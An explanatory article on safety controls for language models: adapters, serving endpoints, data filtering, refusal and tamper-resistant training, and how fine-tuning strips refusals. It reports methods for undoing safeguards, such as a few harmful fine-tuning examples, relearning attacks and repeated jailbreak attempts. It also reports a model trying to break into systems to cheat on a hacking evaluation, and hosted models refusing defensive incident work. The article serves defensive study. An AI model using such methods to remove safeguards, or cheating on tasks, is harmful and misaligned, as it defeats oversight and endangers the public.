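# Safety controls on large language models: base weights, fine-tuned adapters and inference endpoints

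## What the model layer is and what a control map records

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The system people use through a chat window or programming interface usually includes more than this network. Its operator starts with a base model, which is a set of weights (numbers adjusted during training). The operator may add adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the base model's behaviour without altering its original weights. A program called a serving engine runs the weights and generates the text. Users send it requests through an inference endpoint, which consists of a network address and the software around it. Together, these parts form the model layer.

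Safety controls can be applied to base weights, fine-tuned adapters or inference endpoints. A control, or guardrail, is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful behaviour, such as training that leads a model to decline certain requests, a filter on its replies, or a rule about who may use it. A control map records each component, the controls on it, their owner, the evidence that they work and the known gaps.

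The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* uses "model layer" to refer to the model that generates responses. Its companion article, *Applying the CIS Controls to Real‑World AI Environments*, distinguishes the model layer from the agent layer (memory, tools, autonomous workflows) and from the protocol through which a model accesses outside tools and data.

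### One request, from gateway to reply

vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a documentation page for an open-source serving engine, contains a convenient example. A server runs Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and alter its weights. Alongside it the server offers an adapter named "sql-lora" that turns plain questions into database queries. Suppose a company opens this server to its staff, and an analyst asks for a query that lists last month's sales by region.

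The request first reaches the gateway, which verifies the analyst's key, counts the request against a rate limit and checks whether the account may use the model. These controls act on accounts and traffic, so they carry over easily from one model to another. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) observes that a rate limit works the same way for a proprietary model such as GPT-5.5 as for a fine-tuned copy of an open one such as Qwen 3.6. The operator may also run a guard classifier here, a separate model that flags harmful prompts.

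Next the software fits the analyst's words into a prompt template. The template adds markers that separate the speakers, and it usually adds a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Safety instructions in a system prompt are easy to write, but they do not change the model's weights and last only as long as the template does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists templates hidden in software packages among the supply chain's weak points. It also lists tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens, because a tampered tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split.

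The serving engine then reads the request's "model" field. If the field holds the base model's name, the engine runs the base weights alone; if it holds "sql-lora", the engine applies the adapter as well. vLLM can process both kinds of request at the same time, so two colleagues who use the same address may get replies from models with different safety behaviour. The control available at this step is the list of adapters the engine will accept. An operator can fix that list at start-up or allow the engine to load adapters while it runs. vLLM's documentation warns against runtime loading in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, a page on similar serving software, advises operators to keep the loading interface on a trusted administrative network.

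The model generates text through a long series of matrix multiplications. The base weights and the adapter act on the same input, and the engine adds their outputs. Refusal training takes effect during generation, and the operator has no separate switch to turn it on or off. Lee lists the controls available at each stage of serving and finds none for flaws that come from training data or tuning, because the weights are frozen by then. An operator who runs the serving engine can attach an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values while it generates.

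The model returns its reply token by token, and a guard classifier can check it before the analyst sees it or while it streams. Other controls examine longer stretches of use. Lee argues that a single prompt carries almost no information, since one that trips a filter may come from a curious researcher, a typing error or somebody's first probe of the defences, and that the pattern of a whole session is more informative. Operators arrange these steps in different orders, and a small deployment may lack several of them.

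### Pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. Developers start with untrained weights, run very large amounts of text through the network and keep adjusting the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, illustrates the current scale. The 7-billion-parameter model (a parameter is one weight) was trained on about 22 trillion tokens at this stage. The result of pretraining is a pretrained-only model, which continues text. Its training objective does not reward it for answering questions or for declining them.

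Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on example requests and good answers, which, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, updates all of the model's parameters. They often then train the model using human rankings of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further training. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the weights from pairs of better and worse answers. Models learn most of their refusal behaviour during post-training, which can be a small part of total training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pretrain GPT-3, and 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning to produce its instruction-following successor.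 Those models are old, but the supervised stage of the 7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model was also small, at 250 billion tokens, or about 1% of its pretraining total. The K2 Team accepted 16.6 million training examples from public datasets, about 175,000 of them from two safety collections.

Fine-tuning, as operators use the word, is further training for a particular use, such as writing legal letters, querying databases or matching a company's tone of voice. The mathematics can be the same as in post-training, but different people pick the examples, for different reasons. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and produces a second model as large as the original. Türkoğlu notes that putting documents or worked examples into the prompt is not fine-tuning, because it doesn't change the weights.

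The word "base" has two meanings. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows several open models through each stage of post-training, uses it for the pretrained-only checkpoint, as many developers do. In a deployment, the base model is the model the adapter is applied to, usually a post-trained one such as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The difference matters for a control map because a pretrained-only base has had no refusal training.

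### The arithmetic of an adapter

Most adapters follow a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. They froze each weight matrix W0 that they wanted to adapt and trained only a correction to it:

W = W0 + (α/r)BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the correction. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

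In the 7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, for example, the internal representation of each token has 4,096 values, and the attention mechanism has 32 query heads of 128 values each. The query matrix therefore measures 4,096 by 4,096 and holds 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 parameters each, so the adapter for this matrix has 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% of the original. The adapter's size grows in proportion to the rank. The K2 Team's own adapters, which speed up generation and leave the model's output distribution unchanged, use rank 128, which is 6.25% of the same matrix.

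A small file can still have a large effect. The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can change every entry of W0. The low rank restricts the pattern of these changes but not their size.

An operator can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the base model. Hu and colleagues note that merging removes the delay the adapter would otherwise add at inference, because the engine multiplies by one matrix instead of computing two results and adding them. Anyone who still has the adapter can subtract the correction from the merged weights to recover W0. Separate files take much less storage. A full GPT-3 checkpoint takes 350 GB and an adapter 35 MB, so a hundred adapted versions need about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for full copies. Separate adapters are also easier to govern, because an operator can list, replace or delete them. Someone who receives only the merged weights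 sees one ordinary model and has no adapter to subtract.

### Where a control sits, who can remove it and whether it travels

Refusal training, a safety adapter, a guard classifier and an access rule may all be used to block the same harmful request. They differ in where they are in the system, who can remove them and whether a copy of the base model includes them.

| Control | Where it sits | Who can remove it | Does it travel with a copy of the base model? |
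|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Base weights | Anyone able to retrain or edit the weights | Yes |
| Safety adapter | Adapter file, loaded by the serving engine | Whoever configures the engine | Only if someone copies the file too or has merged it |
| Guard classifier | A separate model, called by the server | Whoever runs the endpoint | No |
| Access rule | Gateway or server settings | The gateway's administrator | No |

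In this table, a control can have wide reach without being durable, and vice versa. Refusal training goes wherever the weights go, so a downloaded copy still declines some requests at first, but whoever holds the copy can train it further. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that models can lose safety behaviour after malicious or even benign fine-tuning, and that guard classifiers, though useful at deployment, cannot prevent changes to the weights. An ordinary user cannot delete an access rule, but the rule protects nothing outside the server that enforces it.

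Safety adapters are harder to place because they work in different ways. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) derives a small patch from a post-trained model and attaches it to public fine-tunes of that model. An operator can load or unload the patch without retraining. *CLEAR* (2026) trains its adapter only on unsafe prompts paired with safe answers, then computes a risk score g for each new prompt. For an input h, the adapted part of the model returns Wh + gΔWh, where ΔW is the adapter's correction, so a low score keeps the model close to its frozen base. This control consists of both the adapter file and the code that computes g, so an operator who copies only the file has only part of the control.

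Guard classifiers can also fit more than one of the table's categories. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* describes a library of adapters that carry out safety checks on the base model itself, with no separate guard model. A guard classifier can also be a separate open-weight model, like the one in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. Anyone can download it, but each operator still has to connect it to the model it is meant to guard.

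### Three deployments and who holds the controls

When a provider hosts a model, the customer sends text and gets text back, while the provider keeps the weights, the serving engine and the gateway. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a hosting developer can therefore monitor usage, limit request rates, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. OpenAI trains its models to respond safely and adds further layers that detect unsafe inputs and outputs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. The customer controls only its own part of the prompt and the checks in its own application, and it may not see changes that affect it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports, from an exploratory trial, that a model's behaviour may drift even when the provider announces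 no new version, and proposes that customers run their own compatibility tests.

With a hosted fine-tuned model, the customer supplies the training examples, and the provider trains and serves the result, often as one adapter among many. On Anyscale, a platform for serving models, a customer can query the base model or reach an adapter by putting its name in the request. The provider can still inspect the training data before accepting the job, filter traffic and shut the model off. But the customer's examples have changed the model, possibly including its refusals, so the provider's earlier tests of the base model no longer establish how the served model behaves. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, assigns the base weights, alignment and release decisions to the provider, and domain adaptation and safety patches to the fine-tuning party. Each has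 its own records to keep, and no single actor has a complete view of the system's behaviour or risk.

The operator of a self-hosted open-weight model holds every control and can remove any of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that once the models are released, OpenAI can neither add mitigations nor revoke access, and that some developers will have to rebuild protections that OpenAI's hosted products include.

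That freedom has defensive uses too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts how Hugging Face, which runs a public library of models, investigated an autonomous agent's break-in to its systems in July 2026. The response team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. Hosted models refused some of the work, which Hugging Face attributed to safeguards that treated the material as an attack, and the team finished on a self-hosted copy of the open-weight model GLM 5.2. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted self-hosted model ready for work that hosted models reject, but did not conclude that hosted services should drop their safeguards.

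### What a control map records

A control map puts this information in one place, with a row for each control on each component. A row for the company with the database assistant might look like this.

| Component | Control | Owner | Evidence | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving engine running Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with "sql-lora" | The engine accepts only adapters listed at start-up; runtime loading is off | Platform team | In the last release test, the engine rejected an unlisted adapter | The list does not show how an approved adapter affects refusals |

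No single published standard prescribes this working description. Existing frameworks address much of the same material, including the Center for Internet Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026), which covers model provenance and change control for guardrails.

The component column needs an exact version as well as a name. vLLM has an option to replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name, for developers who train and serve at the same time, so "sql-lora" may be a different adapter on Friday than it was on Monday. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, tells the two apart. Ownership is easy to leave vague when an outside provider runs part of the system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* have auditors confirm that a customer's policy clearly maps the provider's responsibilities.

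Evidence has to match the control beside it. In the sample row, the release test supports only the claim that the engine rejects adapters not on its list. To find out whether "sql-lora" has weakened the refusals of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the platform team would have to send harmful requests to the model with the adapter loaded and record the result in a separate row.

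## Safety controls trained into the base model

A developer can make a base model safer by keeping dangerous material out of its training data, which limits what the model knows. The developer can also train the model to decline dangerous requests, which limits how it uses its knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights. These controls fail under different conditions, so a control map needs a separate row and test for each.

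The first control is data filtering, which determines the text the model learns from. Refusal training follows during post-training. Many developers then add robustness training against attempts to get around the refusals. For open-weight models, researchers have also tried to produce weights that resist later tampering.

### Filtering the training data

A pretraining dataset can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little compute on each one. It also has to separate a paper on modifying a virus from a textbook chapter on the immune system, and filters that use little compute are bad at that. One solution is to run a crude test on every document and a more careful one on the documents the crude test flags.

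In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter and tested it in a controlled experiment. They trained several models from scratch with the same architecture (6.9 billion parameters) and amount of text (550 billion tokens), varying only the filtering. The filter targeted knowledge related to biological weapons. For the crude test, they used an open-weight model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining set, passed without further checks. A small text classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples, could then score the rest and reject any above a threshold. Because the classifier processed only flagged documents, it needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

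The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the annealing phase, a final 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist text. A milder version used the classifier during annealing and removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, so the filter also removed some harmless biology text.

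They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless topics that stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together and the score depends on how probable it finds each one separately.

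The filtered models scored at about chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice test they showed less of the knowledge than the unfiltered model, though a post-training method called circuit breaking suppressed it further. The filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the sensitive biology knowledge by fine-tuning each model on 305 million tokens of text on the subject, for up to 10,000 training steps, and the filtered models still resisted relearning it. They estimated that this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

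O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and someone equipped to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That seems right for knowledge that few people have and that is rarely written down, but it's less reassuring for anything a determined person could collect from published papers. They also acknowledge that nobody yet understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

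The experiment also used small models that had no instruction training and were trained on far less text than current commercial models. A larger model might infer missing facts from related science, which a 6.9-billion-parameter model could not do. The study did not test this.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried, unsuccessfully, to improve on filtering by teaching models false information, which they thought might protect better than ignorance. They had another model rewrite the sensitive papers with errors and added the altered papers to the annealing data. The resulting models were slightly slower to learn the real material during attacks, but otherwise did no better than models trained with filtering alone. In many cases, further training on the false papers raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to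 guess better.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking material

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has tried something similar on a much larger model. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training before the open release. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

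The drop from 90.5% to 81% is therefore a difference between two versions of the new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3, the model it replaces. Its score rose by 47.7 points over K3's and would have risen by 57.2 without the removals, so Moonshot's removals cut the gain by about a sixth.

The effect looks small beside the results in *Deep Ignorance*, for at least two likely reasons. The first is that whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining probably remained in K3.1 Pro's weights. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3 in its launch post on the Kimi website. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security-related data from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and from reinforcement learning.

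The second is that hacking overlaps heavily with programming. Moonshot kept the general coding tasks, and a model that can trace a fault through the source code of a large program already has much of what it needs to exploit one. Success on the test Maier describes depends on this skill. The model gets the source code and a short hint for a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, and has three attempts to solve the task. A filter can find the relatively few documents that contain particular facts about a virus, but a model learns to read code from nearly all the code in the dataset.

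Maier reports that Moonshot did not want an open release to raise the highest level of cyberattack capability of any model, and that the company places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, compared with 81% for K3.1 Pro. The removals were sufficient by that modest standard, but they do little to limit what a stranger can do with the downloaded weights.

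### Refusal training by examples and preferences

Refusal training shapes the model's replies. In the supervised stage, the developer pairs harmful requests with good refusals. The examples also have to include helpful answers to harmless requests that look alarming, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Otherwise the model learns to refuse too often.

In direct preference optimisation, the preferred reply to a harmful request might be a refusal and the rejected one a set of instructions. The method adjusts the weights θ to minimise this quantity:

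L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β · ( log [πθ(y⁺|x) / πref(y⁺|x)] − log [πθ(y⁻|x) / πref(y⁻|x)] ) ) ]

Here x is the request, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. The model in training gives reply y the probability πθ(y|x), and a frozen copy from before this training gives it πref(y|x). Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and E is an average over all the training pairs. The constant β sets how close the model stays to the frozen copy. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to lower the loss.

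At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer. The difference between the logarithms is then about 1.386. With β at 0.1, σ gives 0.535 and the loss drops to 0.626. Training continues in this direction over many thousands of pairs.

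The formula rewards a change in the relative probability of two replies. It has no term for knowledge, so a model can make that change while keeping everything it learned about the subject in pretraining.

### Why refusals can be shallow

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If training makes the first token of a harmful answer a thousand times less likely, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely, even if the probabilities of the later tokens don't change. Refusals and answers tend to differ in their opening words, so training can meet its objective largely by changing how replies begin.

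In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that the safety-trained models they examined differed from their pretrained-only versions mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. Once a reply had started to comply with a harmful request, the rest tended to comply too. They reduced this problem by adding training examples in which a reply starts to comply and then turns into a refusal.

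That diagnosis was useful, but later results suggest that the opening tokens are only part of the problem. A defence can act well beyond them and still leave the knowledge easy to recover. One example is circuit breaking, the method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering. It trains LoRA adapters at several depths in the network to alter the model's activations, the internal values the network computes as it processes text. The training aims to keep activations on harmless text as they were and to make activations on harmful text orthogonal to the originals, so that the two share no common direction. This is meant to disrupt the model's processing of the harmful subject wherever it comes up in a reply.

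Circuit breaking did well against ordinary questions, but the suppressed knowledge quickly returned when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biological weapons. They see this as support for Jain and colleagues' 2023 proposal that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that survive underneath. A little further training can remove the wrapper, and the model doesn't have to relearn the subject.

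### Robustness training and the Astra figures

People who want a forbidden answer rarely stop at the first refusal. They reword the request, wrap it in a story or spread it over a long conversation, and a successful attempt of this kind is called a jailbreak. Robustness training includes such attempts in the training process. Its general form is a contest between an attacker and the model:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(θ; x, δ) ]

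For each request x, the inner step searches for the change δ that maximises the loss L, which is high when the reply is harmful. The outer step then adjusts the weights θ so that this attack does less damage, and the process repeats against new attacks. The change can be a different wording or, in latent adversarial training, a disturbance of the model's activations, which lets the developer search for weaknesses without finding the words that would trigger them. O'Brien and colleagues combined latent adversarial training with circuit breaking and ran four attack steps for every training step. The combination resisted some prompt attacks better than circuit breaking alone, and performed about equally well overall.

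OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, which contain requests for disallowed help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. OpenAI credits "new training techniques for model robustness" but does not describe them. It put more of its effort into the model's own refusals for Astra than it had for GPT-5.6, when it concentrated on classifiers and other measures around the model.

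The share of requests that got past the refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by nearly four-fifths. That is a large improvement for a control inside the weights, but it isn't enough on its own, because an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that declines one version of a request will often decline the next, but the risk from repeated attempts helps explain why OpenAI also runs classifiers on the traffic and investigates accounts.

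A high refusal rate can also come from a model that refuses too readily. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while declining fewer harmless ones. OpenAI still expected its safeguards as a whole to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for people doing defensive security work.

OpenAI also trained Astra to respect limits on its own actions, which matters when a model works as an agent and nobody has asked for anything harmful. To test this, the company took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and added targets in the surrounding systems that a model could break into to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. The production safeguards were not intervening in either case, so the difference reflects the models themselves.

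Trained refusals can also get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the system card, the safety report released with them. OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance decline during development and responded by adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz considers the problem partly mitigated. The 91.5% figure is for GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra.

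SecureBio, an outside organisation that works on biological risks, caught a lapse of this kind before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested the model in several configurations, including one with the biological classifiers around the model switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant in this configuration rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models had refused under the same conditions. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings to OpenAI on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task.

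Throughout the assessment, the variants with full production safeguards refused these requests as well. A test of the finished product would have found nothing wrong, because the outer controls masked the weaknesses in the weights. Testing the weights with those controls off is the only way to learn what the weights contribute, and it requires the provider's cooperation because an ordinary customer cannot switch the classifiers off.

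### A refusal boundary that tightens for some accounts

The refusals described so far apply equally to every user. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to decline a broader range of cyber requests that could serve either attack or defence when they come from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. The model might refuse to tell these accounts how a known flaw works, for example, but answer the same question from other accounts.

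The weights are the same for everyone, so the model presumably receives a signal with the request indicating which boundary to apply. The control then depends on both the weights, where OpenAI trained the ability to behave more strictly, and separate systems that assess the account. If those systems misjudge an account, the model will apply the wrong boundary even when it works as trained. A copy of the weights on another server would still have the trained ability, but without the account assessment.

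This arrangement is cheaper than maintaining a second, stricter model, and it lets OpenAI allow most users more than a single fixed boundary would. It also makes any single refusal rate harder to interpret, because a tester has to record which boundary was in force. OpenAI's account gives the 91.5% figure without that detail.

### Training weights to resist tampering

Robustness training prepares a model for hostile prompts, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make that retraining slow, expensive or damaging to the model's other abilities. Researchers usually measure its success by how many training steps or examples an attacker needs to restore the unwanted behaviour, because no one expects it to make retraining impossible.

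The best-known method is TAR, from Tamirisa and colleagues. Its training loop contains a rehearsal of the attack. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on harmful material for a number of steps, as an attacker would. The next step measures how capable the copy has become and works out how the original weights should change so that the same attack would have achieved less. The developer applies that change to the original, discards the copy and starts again with a different simulated attack. In simplified form, the objective is:

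minimise over θ: L_retain(θ) + λ · E[ L_tamper(a(θ)) ]

The term a(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack a, and L_tamper is low when the attacked model still performs badly at the harmful task. L_retain rises when the model loses ordinary abilities. Without it, the easiest solution would be a model that is bad at everything. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two losses.

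Training a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks takes a lot of compute, because every update to the original model requires a small fine-tuning run. The training also covers only the attacks that the developer simulates, and a real attacker can train for longer or in another way. Latent adversarial training has a similar structure, but its simulated attacker disturbs the model's activations instead of its weights.

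TAR has performed poorly in other researchers' tests. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it was resource-intensive and delicate, but they report that Che and colleagues in 2025, and Qi and colleagues in a separate 2024 paper, both found it weak against fine-tuning attacks. The protected models also wrote less fluently and lost abilities unrelated to the target. Che and colleagues rated circuit breaking as the most tamper-resistant method they tested, but training on encyclopedia text quickly undid its effect. Across the studies that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, attackers could consistently undo existing defences within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often fewer.

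On this evidence, the developer of an open-weight model should assume that someone will remove its refusals. Filtering the training data makes more work for the attacker, but it has to happen before or during the main training, so a developer who wants to protect a finished model has only the weaker methods.

### Lacking knowledge and declining to use it

A less capable model can also be less likely to refuse misuse, as Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra show. The British and American government institutes that test AI models evaluated K3 together in 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they found K3 well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, but that it helped with exploit development and attacks without refusing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, when OpenAI ran it in a configuration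 meant for defensive work. It refuses most attempts to misuse it. Operators need to know both how capable a model is and how reliably it refuses, and a single safety score would hide the difference.

Removing knowledge from a model does not stop someone from supplying it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about sensitive biology with the help of another model and asked them with and without a passage that contained the answer. Their filtered models did well when given the passage, but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two methods complement each other. None of the models resisted the combination of fine-tuning and the passages.

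This weakness matters most for systems with a search tool, which can fetch the missing text themselves. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person could look up such easily found information without the model, so the model may offer limited extra help. That argument is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a task that requires someone to gather many papers and combine them correctly, where a capable model saves the most work.

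Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. In 2025, two groups (Maini and colleagues, and Li and colleagues) removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data. After safety training, their filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies, such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which don't require precise information. They think filtering works better on facts from a small set of specialist documents, because a model not trained on those documents has little to draw on. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. It would also help explain the small effect at Moonshot, if hacking skill develops from general programming as tendencies do from general text.

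In a control map, a training-data filter should be supported by a test of the model's knowledge, run under three conditions: on the released weights, after some fine-tuning, and with relevant documents in the prompt. Refusal training should be supported by the model's refusal rate on harmful requests with the outer controls switched off, along with its refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble them. A model that answers a dangerous question wrongly passes the knowledge test but fails the refusal test, because it lacked the knowledge but still tried to answer.

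A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing knowledge when it is supplied in a prompt, and a provider that hosts its own model can take advantage of this. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the sensitive knowledge and keeping that knowledge in a separate database, which the provider connects only for users it trusts. A vaccine researcher could then get detailed help from the same model that gives other users little help on the subject.

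## How fine-tuning changes a model's safety behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on loan decisions or medical questions can weaken its refusals, even when every training example is harmless and the operator doesn't want to change what the model refuses. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve existing refusals. The loss ranges from nothing measurable to most of the model's refusals.

### Why training on a new task can weaken refusals

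Supervised fine-tuning minimises the model's average error on the new examples:

L_task(θ) = −E[ log πθ(y|x) ]

Here x is a request from the new dataset, y is the answer the operator wants, and πθ(y|x) is again the probability that the model gives that answer. If the dataset contains 5,000 billing questions, training makes the operator's answers to them more likely. The formula has no term for harmful requests, so a change in how the model handles them doesn't affect the score.

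Suppose a second loss, L_refuse, is high when the model answers harmful requests. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. A small training step of size η moves the weights against the gradient of L_task, and this changes the refusal loss by approximately:

ΔL_refuse ≈ −η ( ∇L_refuse · ∇L_task )

Fine-tuning leaves refusals unchanged when its gradient is at right angles to ∇L_refuse, the gradient of the refusal loss, because the dot product of the two is zero. If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, the dot product is negative, so L_refuse rises and refusals weaken. Researchers call this gradient conflict. Ordinary fine-tuning never computes ∇L_refuse, so it can't correct the damage.

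An adapter doesn't avoid the problem by leaving the base weights frozen, because the refusals depend on the combined output.

Gradient conflict explains how refusals can weaken, but not why they often weaken before other abilities do. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, that the model keeps its internal representation of what is harmful, but fine-tuning disrupts the pathway from that representation to the output. This pathway depends on relatively few directions in the weights, so a small update can break it. In their experiments, refusals could collapse after 100 harmless examples while general abilities declined only mildly. A few safety examples then restored the refusals, which would be surprising if the model had lost its representation of what is harmful. LoRA reduced the early collapse, but protected less with more fine-tuning.

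Other researchers emphasise different causes. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several more proposals, including an "elasticity" effect in which further training pulls a model back towards its pretraining, because pretraining used so much more data. These accounts can all be true. The idea that safety occupies its own small region of the weights is more doubtful. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ponkshe and colleagues, who could not cleanly separate safety updates from capability updates.

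### Harmful, harmless and deliberately chosen data

Openly harmful training data pairs requests for dangerous help with answers that comply, so training directly rewards compliance. When the data is harmless, such as maths problems or customer questions, any loss of refusals is accidental. Someone can also deliberately choose examples that look harmless but weaken the model's refusals.

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested all three kinds of data on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, summarises the results. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's public service, undid many of its refusals. The model then complied with a broad range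 of harmful requests, including tasks the examples did not cover. The researchers concluded that the training had removed a general restraint, not taught the model new harmful skills. Popular, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less than the other two kinds did.

Harmful data still has a strong effect on newer models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on 5,000 examples, 250 of them openly harmful. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct refused 82% of the harmful test requests and Qwen3-4B Instruct refused all of them. Afterwards, they refused 4% and 6%. When all 5,000 examples came from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, they refused 95% and 99%.

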